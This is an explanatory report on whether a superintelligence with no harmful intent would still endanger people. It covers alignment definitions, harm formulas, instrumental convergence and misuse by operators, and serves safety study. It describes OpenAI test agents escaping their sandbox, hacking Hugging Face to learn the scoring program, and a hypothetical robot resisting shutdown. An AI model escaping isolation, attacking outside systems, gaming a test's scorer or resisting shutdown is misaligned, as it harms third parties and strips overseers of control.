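# Whether people can be protected from a superintelligent system that does not intend harm

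## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that popular accounts of the danger often begin with a machine that becomes conscious, turns on its creators and decides to destroy humanity. This report asks instead whether people would be safe from a superintelligence that has no aim of hurting anyone, if most people take care that it does not manipulate or trap them.

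No developer has publicly shown a system that meets the definition, so claims about superintelligence are either extrapolated from weaker systems or based on argument alone. Weaker systems can already do coordinated technical work that nobody asked for. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found unexpected ways to communicate with each other, gained access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had caused the attack and that it had realised this only afterwards.

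### The hopeful argument

In its simplest form the reassuring answer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does not intend to harm anyone.
2. People avoid the uses of the system that would manipulate or trap them.
3. So people are safe.

If the first premise is true, nobody has to fear a machine that plots against its makers, and if the second is true, few people will entrust their judgement or savings to a product that exploits them. But the conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that a person can be harmed only through the system's own aims or through that person's own careless use of it. This premise could be false in at least four ways even if premises 1 and 2 are true.

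An operator, meaning whoever directs the system's work, may want to do harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A system that aims only to do what its operator asks does not itself intend harm, and it may never learn what the work is for. People who lose electricity in such an attack may never have used the system.

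A system may also do damage that it did not foresee. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. A more intelligent system should make fewer such errors, but it still would not know every relevant fact.

People can become dependent on a system that helps them honestly. Suppose a city lets a superintelligent system run its waterworks, and the system runs them well and reports truthfully on everything it does. Over twenty years, the city's engineers retire and it doesn't replace them. Nobody has deceived the city, but it can no longer switch the system off, or refuse new terms from the company that supplies it, without risking its water.

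Other people's choices also affect people who have nothing to do with the system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe states that use AI to find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its ability to strike back has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive. They offer the scenario as an illustration and leave its plausibility open, but if it happened, people in the targeted areas could not protect themselves by being careful with AI products.

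A defender can repair the argument by widening the premises. "People" in premise 2 could include every operator and every government, and premise 1 could require that the system foresee and prevent harm as well as not intend it. The inference is then much better, but the premises assume most of what the defender had to show. An individual also can no longer make premise 2 true by being careful.

### Superintelligence and intent alignment

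In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either. Bostrom thought it too loosely integrated to count as an intellect, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. The inclusion of social skills matters for premise 2 because such a system would, by definition, be better at persuasion than the people trying to resist it.

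Shah and colleagues write about a less capable system than superintelligence, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human level, but they leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

Bostrom also gave a reason to think that premise 1, once true, would stay true. A system with a definite top goal judges every option by that goal. If the goal is friendly, replacing it with a hostile one would make the friendly outcome less likely, so the system has no reason to do it. Bostrom acknowledged that this applies only to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one.

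Researchers usually discuss premise 1 as a question of alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an aligned assistant can still misread an instruction, overlook a bad side effect or fail to realise that H would mind it. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned, even though H actually prefers oranges.

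Christiano conceded that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained system. He rejected the idea that a system wants whatever its training optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not generally try to maximise it.

Intent alignment requires more than the absence of ill will. In Bostrom's well-known example, a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has nothing against people but would still turn the earth into paperclip factories. This system satisfies Premise 1, taken literally. Testing the hopeful argument fairly therefore means assuming the stronger property, intent alignment, and asking what can still go wrong.

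Much depends on who H is. The developer is the organisation that trains a system and controls its design. The operator may be the developer or someone else, and a user is anyone who gives the system instructions while it works. If a hospital sets a system to work on patient records, the hospital is the operator and a nurse who asks it a question is a user, but the patient whose treatment depends on the answer may be neither. H is the system's alignment target, the person or group whose goals it serves, and Christiano's definition doesn't limit who H may be or what H may want. Bostrom warned early on that the makers of a superintelligence might give it the goal of serving only themselves, or whoever commissioned it.

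Deployment means putting a system to use, inside or outside the developer's organisation, with a given set of users, permissions and safeguards. One trained system can therefore have many deployments, some much riskier than others.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, analysts mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly when they intended harm, as with a video faked to cause political disruption. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that year that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also look further back, at the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, which they called structure.

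The perspectives differ in whether one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. In cases of misuse or accident, an attacker with other motives or a more cautious engineer could have done so, but where the causes are structural, a change in one agent's behaviour would have made little difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural harm to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Their examples include lost jobs, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy, along with two historical cases, the railways before the First World War and Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. Harm of this kind can happen when the technology works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it.

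Shah and colleagues use four classes, grouped by the kind of remedy each needs. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the hopeful argument.

| Class | What happens | Main driver | Do premises 1 and 2 exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user | No |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile system | Mostly |
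| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | A complex world | No |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | No |

Premise 1 rules out most misalignment, but not all of it, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. For them, a model knowingly causes harm even if it learned in training to sincerely believe that the harmful action is good. Such a model intends no harm in the ordinary sense, so premise 1 does not rule it out.

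Their definition of misuse has a different gap. It only counts uses that go against the developer's wishes, so it excludes a developer who uses its own system to harm other people. A broader definition, the intentional use of a system to cause harm, includes that developer. It also fits the concern in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

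Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. The structural risks listed in *Risk Areas*, a web summary of the paper, include AI companions that distort genuine relationships and a gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. The paper's technical programme therefore leaves out much of the harm that an honest, well-meaning system could cause.

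The categories in all of these schemes overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control, which is both misuse and misalignment. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger, but not what share of the danger is structural.

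In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected more sharply to the older pair of terms. He argued that calling a catastrophe an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who neglected an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the catastrophe. Krueger instead expects that, without regulation, people will deploy AI recklessly, because most are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

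Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Steven Byrnes pointed to the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep some term for outcomes that the people who switched the system on never wanted. Yet he accepted Krueger's main point, that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. If two countries each use AGI to try to win a war and the fighting kills everyone, he would call the result neither an accident nor misuse.

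The law has a finer scale, which a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out. It runs from intent through oblique intent (the person knows that the side effect will follow), recklessness (knows that it may) and negligence (should have known) down to accident (could not have been expected to know). This seems to settle most of the dispute, because a harm that nobody aimed at can fall into any of the last four categories, and only an accident leaves everyone free of blame. Premise 1 is about the system's intentions, so it can be true even if the developer is reckless.

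### What would count as safe

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three irreversible outcomes. Human extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of recovering it.

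These definitions are strict. A disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives, and a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can replace the machines or revise their objectives. The power cut in the grid example is a serious but recoverable harm, and evidence that AI can cause power cuts is very weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

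Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of a permanent outcome as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E stands for any of the three outcomes, C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q for the probability of escaping all three outcomes once C has happened. No numbers are assigned to these terms, and the formula only separates the ways E can happen. It is useful because its second term covers permanent loss without any catastrophe, such as disempowerment through slow delegation. Preventing every AI catastrophe would reduce the first term to zero but leave the second unchanged.

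"Safe" can also mean either that harm is ruled out or that the risk is acceptably low. In the first sense, a single open route to harm refutes the hopeful argument's conclusion, so the four examples are enough to refute it. In the second sense, the examples do much less to refute it. People would very likely be safer with both premises true than with both false, and the argument is then about how much risk remains.

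Shah and colleagues work with the second meaning. They considered approaches that might offer general theoretical guarantees, doubted that these would be ready in time, and gave weight to methods that developers can apply sooner. Their goal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Against misuse, a developer can argue that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it has the ability, the developer must use adversarial testing to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level. The developer of a superintelligence can hardly make the first argument, because a superintelligence by definition has almost every intellectual ability that someone might misuse, so the case has to rest on the safeguards. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that present tests can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that researchers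 do not yet know how to estimate the overall risk from that measurement.

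## How a system can harm people without intending to

Premise 1 of the hopeful argument is that the system does not intend to harm anyone. Before relying on it, it helps to separate four attitudes that a system could have to a harm it causes:

- It intends the harm, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else.
- It foresees the harm as a side effect, would rather avoid it, and acts anyway.
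- It is indifferent, so the harm makes no difference to what it does.
- It intends that no harm be done, and chooses its actions partly for that reason.

Premise 1 excludes only intended harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, so the fire leaves him 6 better off. Even if he cares about Alice's loss and counts it as 3, he is still 3 better off and lights the fire. He holds back only if he counts her loss as more than 6. If Bob intended that Alice come to no harm, he would at least move her car first, even if doing so left him somewhat worse off.

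If Alice loses her car as a side effect of something Bob does, her loss is the same whether he is indifferent or sorry. A superintelligence should foresee more of its side effects than Bob could, but that foresight protects people only if the system also gives those effects enough weight when it decides what to do.

### Double effect

Many philosophers think that the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters morally. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, permits some acts that have a bad effect. In its common form it sets four conditions:

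1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent aims only at the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine may permit the first attack, but it forbids the second because the second pilot uses the deaths to achieve his goal.

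Premise 1 guarantees only that the system meets the doctrine's conditions about aims. Whether the good justifies the bad depends on how the system weighs its side effects, and it can weigh them badly, or not at all, without intending any of them. The doctrine also concerns what an agent may do, rather than how safe other people are. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject it, but even if it is correct, the civilians near the factory are no safer when the pilot does not intend to harm them.

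The law is often stricter than the doctrine, because oblique intent (Ward and colleagues call it indirect intent) also covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths of the people on board. A defender of the hopeful argument could read premise 1 in this wider sense, which would exclude almost certain side effects but still allow those that are merely likely.

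### A formal test of intention

People disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. Ward and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by defining intention through the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome certain to happen anyway, it would be equally happy to do something else. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends the payment, because he would not burn the garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway. But he would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend the loss of the car.

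The formal version compares two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and U the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by its own lights. The agent intends an outcome O if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and an alternative π′, such that:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

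E is the expected value, calculated from the agent's own beliefs. The left side is the value the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the value it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about anyway. For the insurance payment, the inequality is 6 ≤ 10, which is true. For the car, it is 6 ≤ 0 if Bob is indifferent and 3 ≤ −3 if he is sorry. Both are false, so the test treats the two cases alike. The test also identifies the Bob who intends to protect Alice, because he would not bother to move a car that was already safe.

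Two refinements stop the definition from counting accidental effects as intended. First, Y must be as small as possible, so a woman who gives to charity for several reasons does not also intend to receive the charity's newsletter. Second, the full definition fixes Y only in particular circumstances, so a spy who signals to lure submarines into a minefield does not intend the loss of a submarine that never receives the signal and enters by chance.

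Under this definition, an agent intends the means it uses as well as its end. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If it carries out this plan, it intends every step, so it can intend to thwart the person reaching for the switch without bearing them any ill will. Premise 1 must therefore exclude harm as a means as well as harm as an end, since the absence of ill will guarantees only that harm is not an end.

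Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. A developer could thus rule out intended harm by building a perfectly indifferent system, one whose utility does not depend on anything that happens to people.

A system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so the paper proposes a behavioural test of whether the system changes course when the outcome is brought about in advance. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route.

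The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may simply have made the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. Their definition assumes a system that adapts its behaviour almost optimally to its circumstances, and they say it is unclear how far language models meet that assumption.

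### What counts as harm

A system that intends no harm needs a standard for what counts as harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds on the most widely accepted philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not done it.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it.

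To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues choose a default action, here giving no treatment. Let y be the outcome that occurred and y* an outcome that the default could have produced in the same case. The harm is then:

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

U is now the patient's utility, and the sum runs over every possible y*. With the "max", only cases where the patient would have been better off under the default count as harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the chance that a patient dies under treatment and would have lived without it. That is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. A matching formula for benefit gives 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Both treatments therefore have a net gain of 0.3, so a system that uses only recovery rates cannot distinguish them.

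A faithful assistant can cause harm in the same way. Alice invests $80, and her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20. If it maximises her expected return, it chooses 20, and what would have been a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss, even though the assistant's only objective is to make her richer. Richens and colleagues propose that a system subtract a penalty for expected harm from its objective. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90 per cent and reduces the effect by only 2 per cent.

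One theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actual outcomes will recommend needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is, but it means that good results in testing cannot show that a system avoids harm in general.

The comparison with what would otherwise have happened has three well-known difficulties, one of which is omission. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she has hardly harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here is for Alice to give nothing. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, so keeping them would harm him.

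Pre-emption is harder to account for. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, so Bob would have lost them anyway. To explain why Alice still harms him, Richens and colleagues measure the direct effect of her theft while holding Eve's behaviour fixed. But this method gives the wrong answer if Alice shoots a captive to spare him being tortured to death by Eve, because whether Alice harms him depends on what Eve would have done. They conclude that direct and total harm measure different things, and that no single formula covers both.

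Finally, whether a system "does no harm" can depend on the baseline its developer chose to measure harm against, because the mathematics does not determine one. Suppose a company releases a system that ruins a profession, and a rival would have released a similar one a month later. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the company has done almost no harm, but the direct effect of its release is large. Similarly, a system that withholds a cure harms nobody if the baseline is a world without the system, but it harms many if the baseline assumes a duty to treat patients.

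### When the goal leaves something out

Indifference can come about by accident, when a developer gives a system a goal that omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how bad the result can be. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several features of the world and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can improve only if another gets worse.
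- The system's objective covers only some of the features and never changes.
- The system pushes this objective as high as it will go, and has no other link to what people want.

Wherever the system settles, every feature omitted from its objective must be at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled there.

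The gains could still outweigh the losses. The main theorem adds a condition called compactness, which loosely requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough, the total value to people eventually falls below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition, at least one incomplete objective lets the system keep increasing its score while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

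For example, a city might tell a system to maximise the water it delivers (A) but forget to include the health of the river (B). On both scales, zero is an acceptable level, and limited resources mean A + B can't exceed 10. Each point above zero adds 1 to the total value for the city, and each point below zero subtracts 3.

| Water delivered (A) | River health (B) | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|
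| −2 | 12 | −6 + 12 = 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 20 | −10 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| 110 | −100 | 110 − 300 = −190 |

At first the system ends a water shortage and everyone gains. Once the river falls below an acceptable level, each further point of water adds 1 in value while the damage to the river subtracts 3, but the system's score keeps rising because it leaves out the river. If the river cannot get worse than −10, the process stops at a value of −10. "Without limit" therefore applies only where the omitted feature has no worst possible state. Most real things have one, such as a dead river, but for human life it is extinction.

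Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that pursues advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The resource limit in the example keeps every feature between −10 and 10, so the example does not show an unlimited decline.

They also examine two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every feature that its objective omits. A higher score would then mean a real gain, but the system would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to revise the objective as they go. If the system may waste resources freely, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. If it does not waste them, frequent revisions can guarantee improvement, provided that the system changes the world slowly relative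 to how fast people react and doesn't stop them from revising its objective. A superintelligence would make the speed requirement very hard to meet. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among those that discuss a different precaution, limiting how powerfully a system can optimise.

The most doubtful assumption is that the system's objective is fixed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a superintelligence need not take instructions so literally. He discusses a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a system would do with real laboratories,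 but it suggests that current models understand much that their instructions don't state.

A system's understanding of people's interests helps them less when its operator disregards those interests deliberately. An intent-aligned system that works for a water company may have full information about why the river matters to the villages downstream. If the company also has this information and does not care, the system can represent the company's wishes completely and still leave out the villagers' interests. A system that protected the villagers against its own operator would be closer to a benevolent guardian than to an aligned assistant.

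### Instrumental convergence and its critics

So far the system has damaged things that its goal left out. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, says that a system may also come into conflict with people over the means to its goal, almost whatever the goal is. The argument has four steps:

1. Some things, such as staying in operation, having resources and keeping options open, help with nearly any goal.
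2. A capable system pursues what helps with its goal.
3. So a capable system will tend to pursue these things, even if its goal is harmless.
4. If it is capable enough, its success will leave people without power over their own future.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the idea with Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". It also describes a formal version by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a state as its average value across many goals, and prove that in a wide class of environments, the best policies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to high-power states.

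Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks the argument for catastrophe needs much more than that. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims: that power may help agents reach their goals, that many agents may pursue it, and that many may pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. Systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but the misalignment could be as minor as placing too much value on people drinking green tea.

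Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and that seizing extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. He adds that seizing extreme power has drawbacks and that more specialised means may work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people. They also argue that many goals are open-ended, like "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", so more power always helps to achieve them. Finally, they argue that a system with enough capacity could use the specialised means and seek power as well, just as people who know that water matters most for survival still look after their health.

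Gallow, another philosopher, argues that if an agent's desires are random, convergence makes certain choices more likely but does not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that its own argument for such an incentive does not depend on random goals, but concedes that we cannot make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve sequences of decisions, in which power gained early can be useful later.

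Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly supports the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He models ignorance about a system's goals as a random choice among all possible goals, and shows that power is then convergent in a precise sense. He also proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals, so in many situations the thesis yields no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence is the system most likely to have such a chance. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because alignment may not be hard.

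On balance, the thesis is a serious problem for premise 1 read literally. A system with no ill will and a narrow goal has a reason to gain power and, by assumption, no reason to stop. The thesis is a much weaker objection to intent alignment. A system that is trying to do what its operator wants resembles Thorstad outside the bank, provided that the operator does not want it to seize power. Developers might also avoid the problem by building systems without goals.

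### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents did harm without any apparent wish to. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably played a role.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings that August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers seemed less important to them. Its account of the main motive does not include hurting Hugging Face.

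Ward and colleagues' definition suggests asking whether the agents would still have broken in if they had already known how the scoring worked. If METR is right about the motive, most of them probably would not have. In that case, they intended to learn about the scoring and intended the break-in as a means, while the trouble it caused the company was a side effect. If unauthorised access is itself a harm, they intended a harm without wishing anyone ill, and the doctrine of double effect would not excuse them.

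It is harder to tell whether the agents foresaw the damage and discounted it or gave it no weight at all, and a finding about their main motive does not settle this. The agents that attacked clearly gave too little weight to protecting outsiders. The roughly 500 that stayed out may have done so out of caution, but they may also have lacked the opportunity or been busy with something else.

The agents had no wish to harm Hugging Face, but this did not protect the company because it gave them no reason to leave it alone. Either agents that gave real weight to the company's interests or isolation that worked could have protected it.

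The case is some evidence that present systems use means that help them reach their goals even when this harms other people. It is weak evidence for Thorstad's strongest claim, because learning how a test is scored is far less extreme than taking control of humanity, and agents assigned to hacking tasks are not typical AI systems. It is also not evidence of how an intent-aligned system would behave, because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone.

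## Misuse of an obedient system by its operators

If the operator of an intent-aligned system wants to carry out an attack, better alignment makes that operator more dangerous.

A system that knowingly wrecks a hospital's computers on its operator's orders intends the damage by Ward and colleagues' test, because it would not attack the computers if they were going to fail anyway. It therefore violates premise 1 of the hopeful argument. But a system may not know what its work is for, because poisoners ask many of the same questions as toxicologists, and burglars ask many of the same questions as security testers.

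### From obedience to power

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on an argument that the philosopher Simon Friederich made in 2023. Applied to a superintelligence, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is.
2. A superintelligence gives the people who direct it enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. Sooner or later, someone who directs one will want to use that power against others.
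4. Nobody else will be able to stop them.
5. So an intent-aligned superintelligence will probably lead to a catastrophe in time.

The claim about obedience is true by definition, but real systems are not perfectly obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that GPT-4 refuses some requests even when its designers make them. Refusal is weak protection against designers, though, because they can usually retrain the system to comply.

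Anyone who thinks a misaligned system could overpower humanity should also think that people who control an aligned one could. Someone who doubts that intelligence brings so much power can consistently reject both claims. Power also depends on what rivals have. If five governments had equally good systems, none could dominate the others merely by owning one. Friederich thinks such a balance might help but doubts that it would last. A hostile use of AI is harder to deter than a nuclear attack because it could stay covert and deniable, while a nuclear explosion is obvious.

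Whether someone eventually misuses an obedient system depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be tyrant has a 1 per cent chance each year of gaining control of such a system. The chance of this happening within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. But if better institutions halve the yearly risk every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Friederich expects something closer to the constant risk, because operators change, power corrupts, and the temptation lasts as long as the systems do. He sees misalignment, by contrast, mainly as a danger of the transition that largely passes once developers have learned to build aligned systems.

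### Whose goals the system serves

If a system is aligned with a particular person or group and gives no weight to anyone else's aims, nothing limits how badly it may frustrate those aims. The danger therefore seems to follow from the meaning of "aligned" alone.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that it does not. If A includes every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally in their own right, then the argument no longer identifies anyone whose interests the system would ignore.

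A system with such a broad target could not simply obey, because the members of A want incompatible things. It would have to weigh their wishes against each other, and it would presumably refuse a member who asked it to subjugate the rest. How well this protected people would depend on how fairly it weighed their wishes. Developers also have reasons to choose a narrower target. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies can charge more for a system that does what the paying user wants.

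A practical version of the argument may still hold, because even a broad target may not last. Developers steer current systems with general-purpose techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. The same techniques can make a model less honest or direct it towards goals that its first developer would have rejected. Someone with enough access could therefore take a system that serves everybody and retrain it to serve a faction.

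Alignment research also removes an obstacle to misuse. A dictator could not carry out a long plan with a system that kept ignoring his instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they call the matter speculative and examine only a few techniques. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, because a large enough drop in the risk of AI takeover could justify some increase in the risk of misuse.

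The tradeoff is not strict, partly because alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself but still be too unreliable for a tyrant to depend on. It might also pose both dangers, if it obeys well enough to carry out a single catastrophic order but is still liable to turn on its operator later.

It also matters whether the system's goals change when its operator's do. Suppose a health ministry has a system that shares its aim of stopping epidemics, and a new minister wants to track political opponents instead. A statically aligned system, which matches the ministry's goals only at one time, keeps working on epidemics, while a dynamically aligned one adopts the new aim. Static alignment therefore makes long-term misuse harder, but the system may also resist a good minister who wants to correct an old mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open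 which kind present techniques produce. Christiano defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants. This fits dynamic alignment better, so the hopeful argument relies on the kind that is easier to misuse.

### Users, developers, governments and thieves

The safeguards against misuse depend on what the person misusing the system controls. A user controls only the requests, whereas a developer controls the training and the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves.

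| Who misuses the system | What they control | Safeguards that bear on them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their requests | Refusals, identity checks, monitoring, closing accounts | A harmful request can look legitimate |
| Developers | Training, weights and most safeguards | Outside audits, divided authority within the company, disclosure of training goals | Auditors see only what they have access to |
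| Governments | Law, armed force and sometimes the developer | Courts, legislatures, limits on military use | The government may control its own overseers |
| Thieves | A stolen copy of the weights | Computer security, vetting of staff | The developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copy |

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models "could support biological weapons development". This is Anthropic's own account, and "could support" does not show that the scientists meant harm. But it indicates that checking users' professional expertise, which often earns them access, is not enough to establish what they will use a system for.

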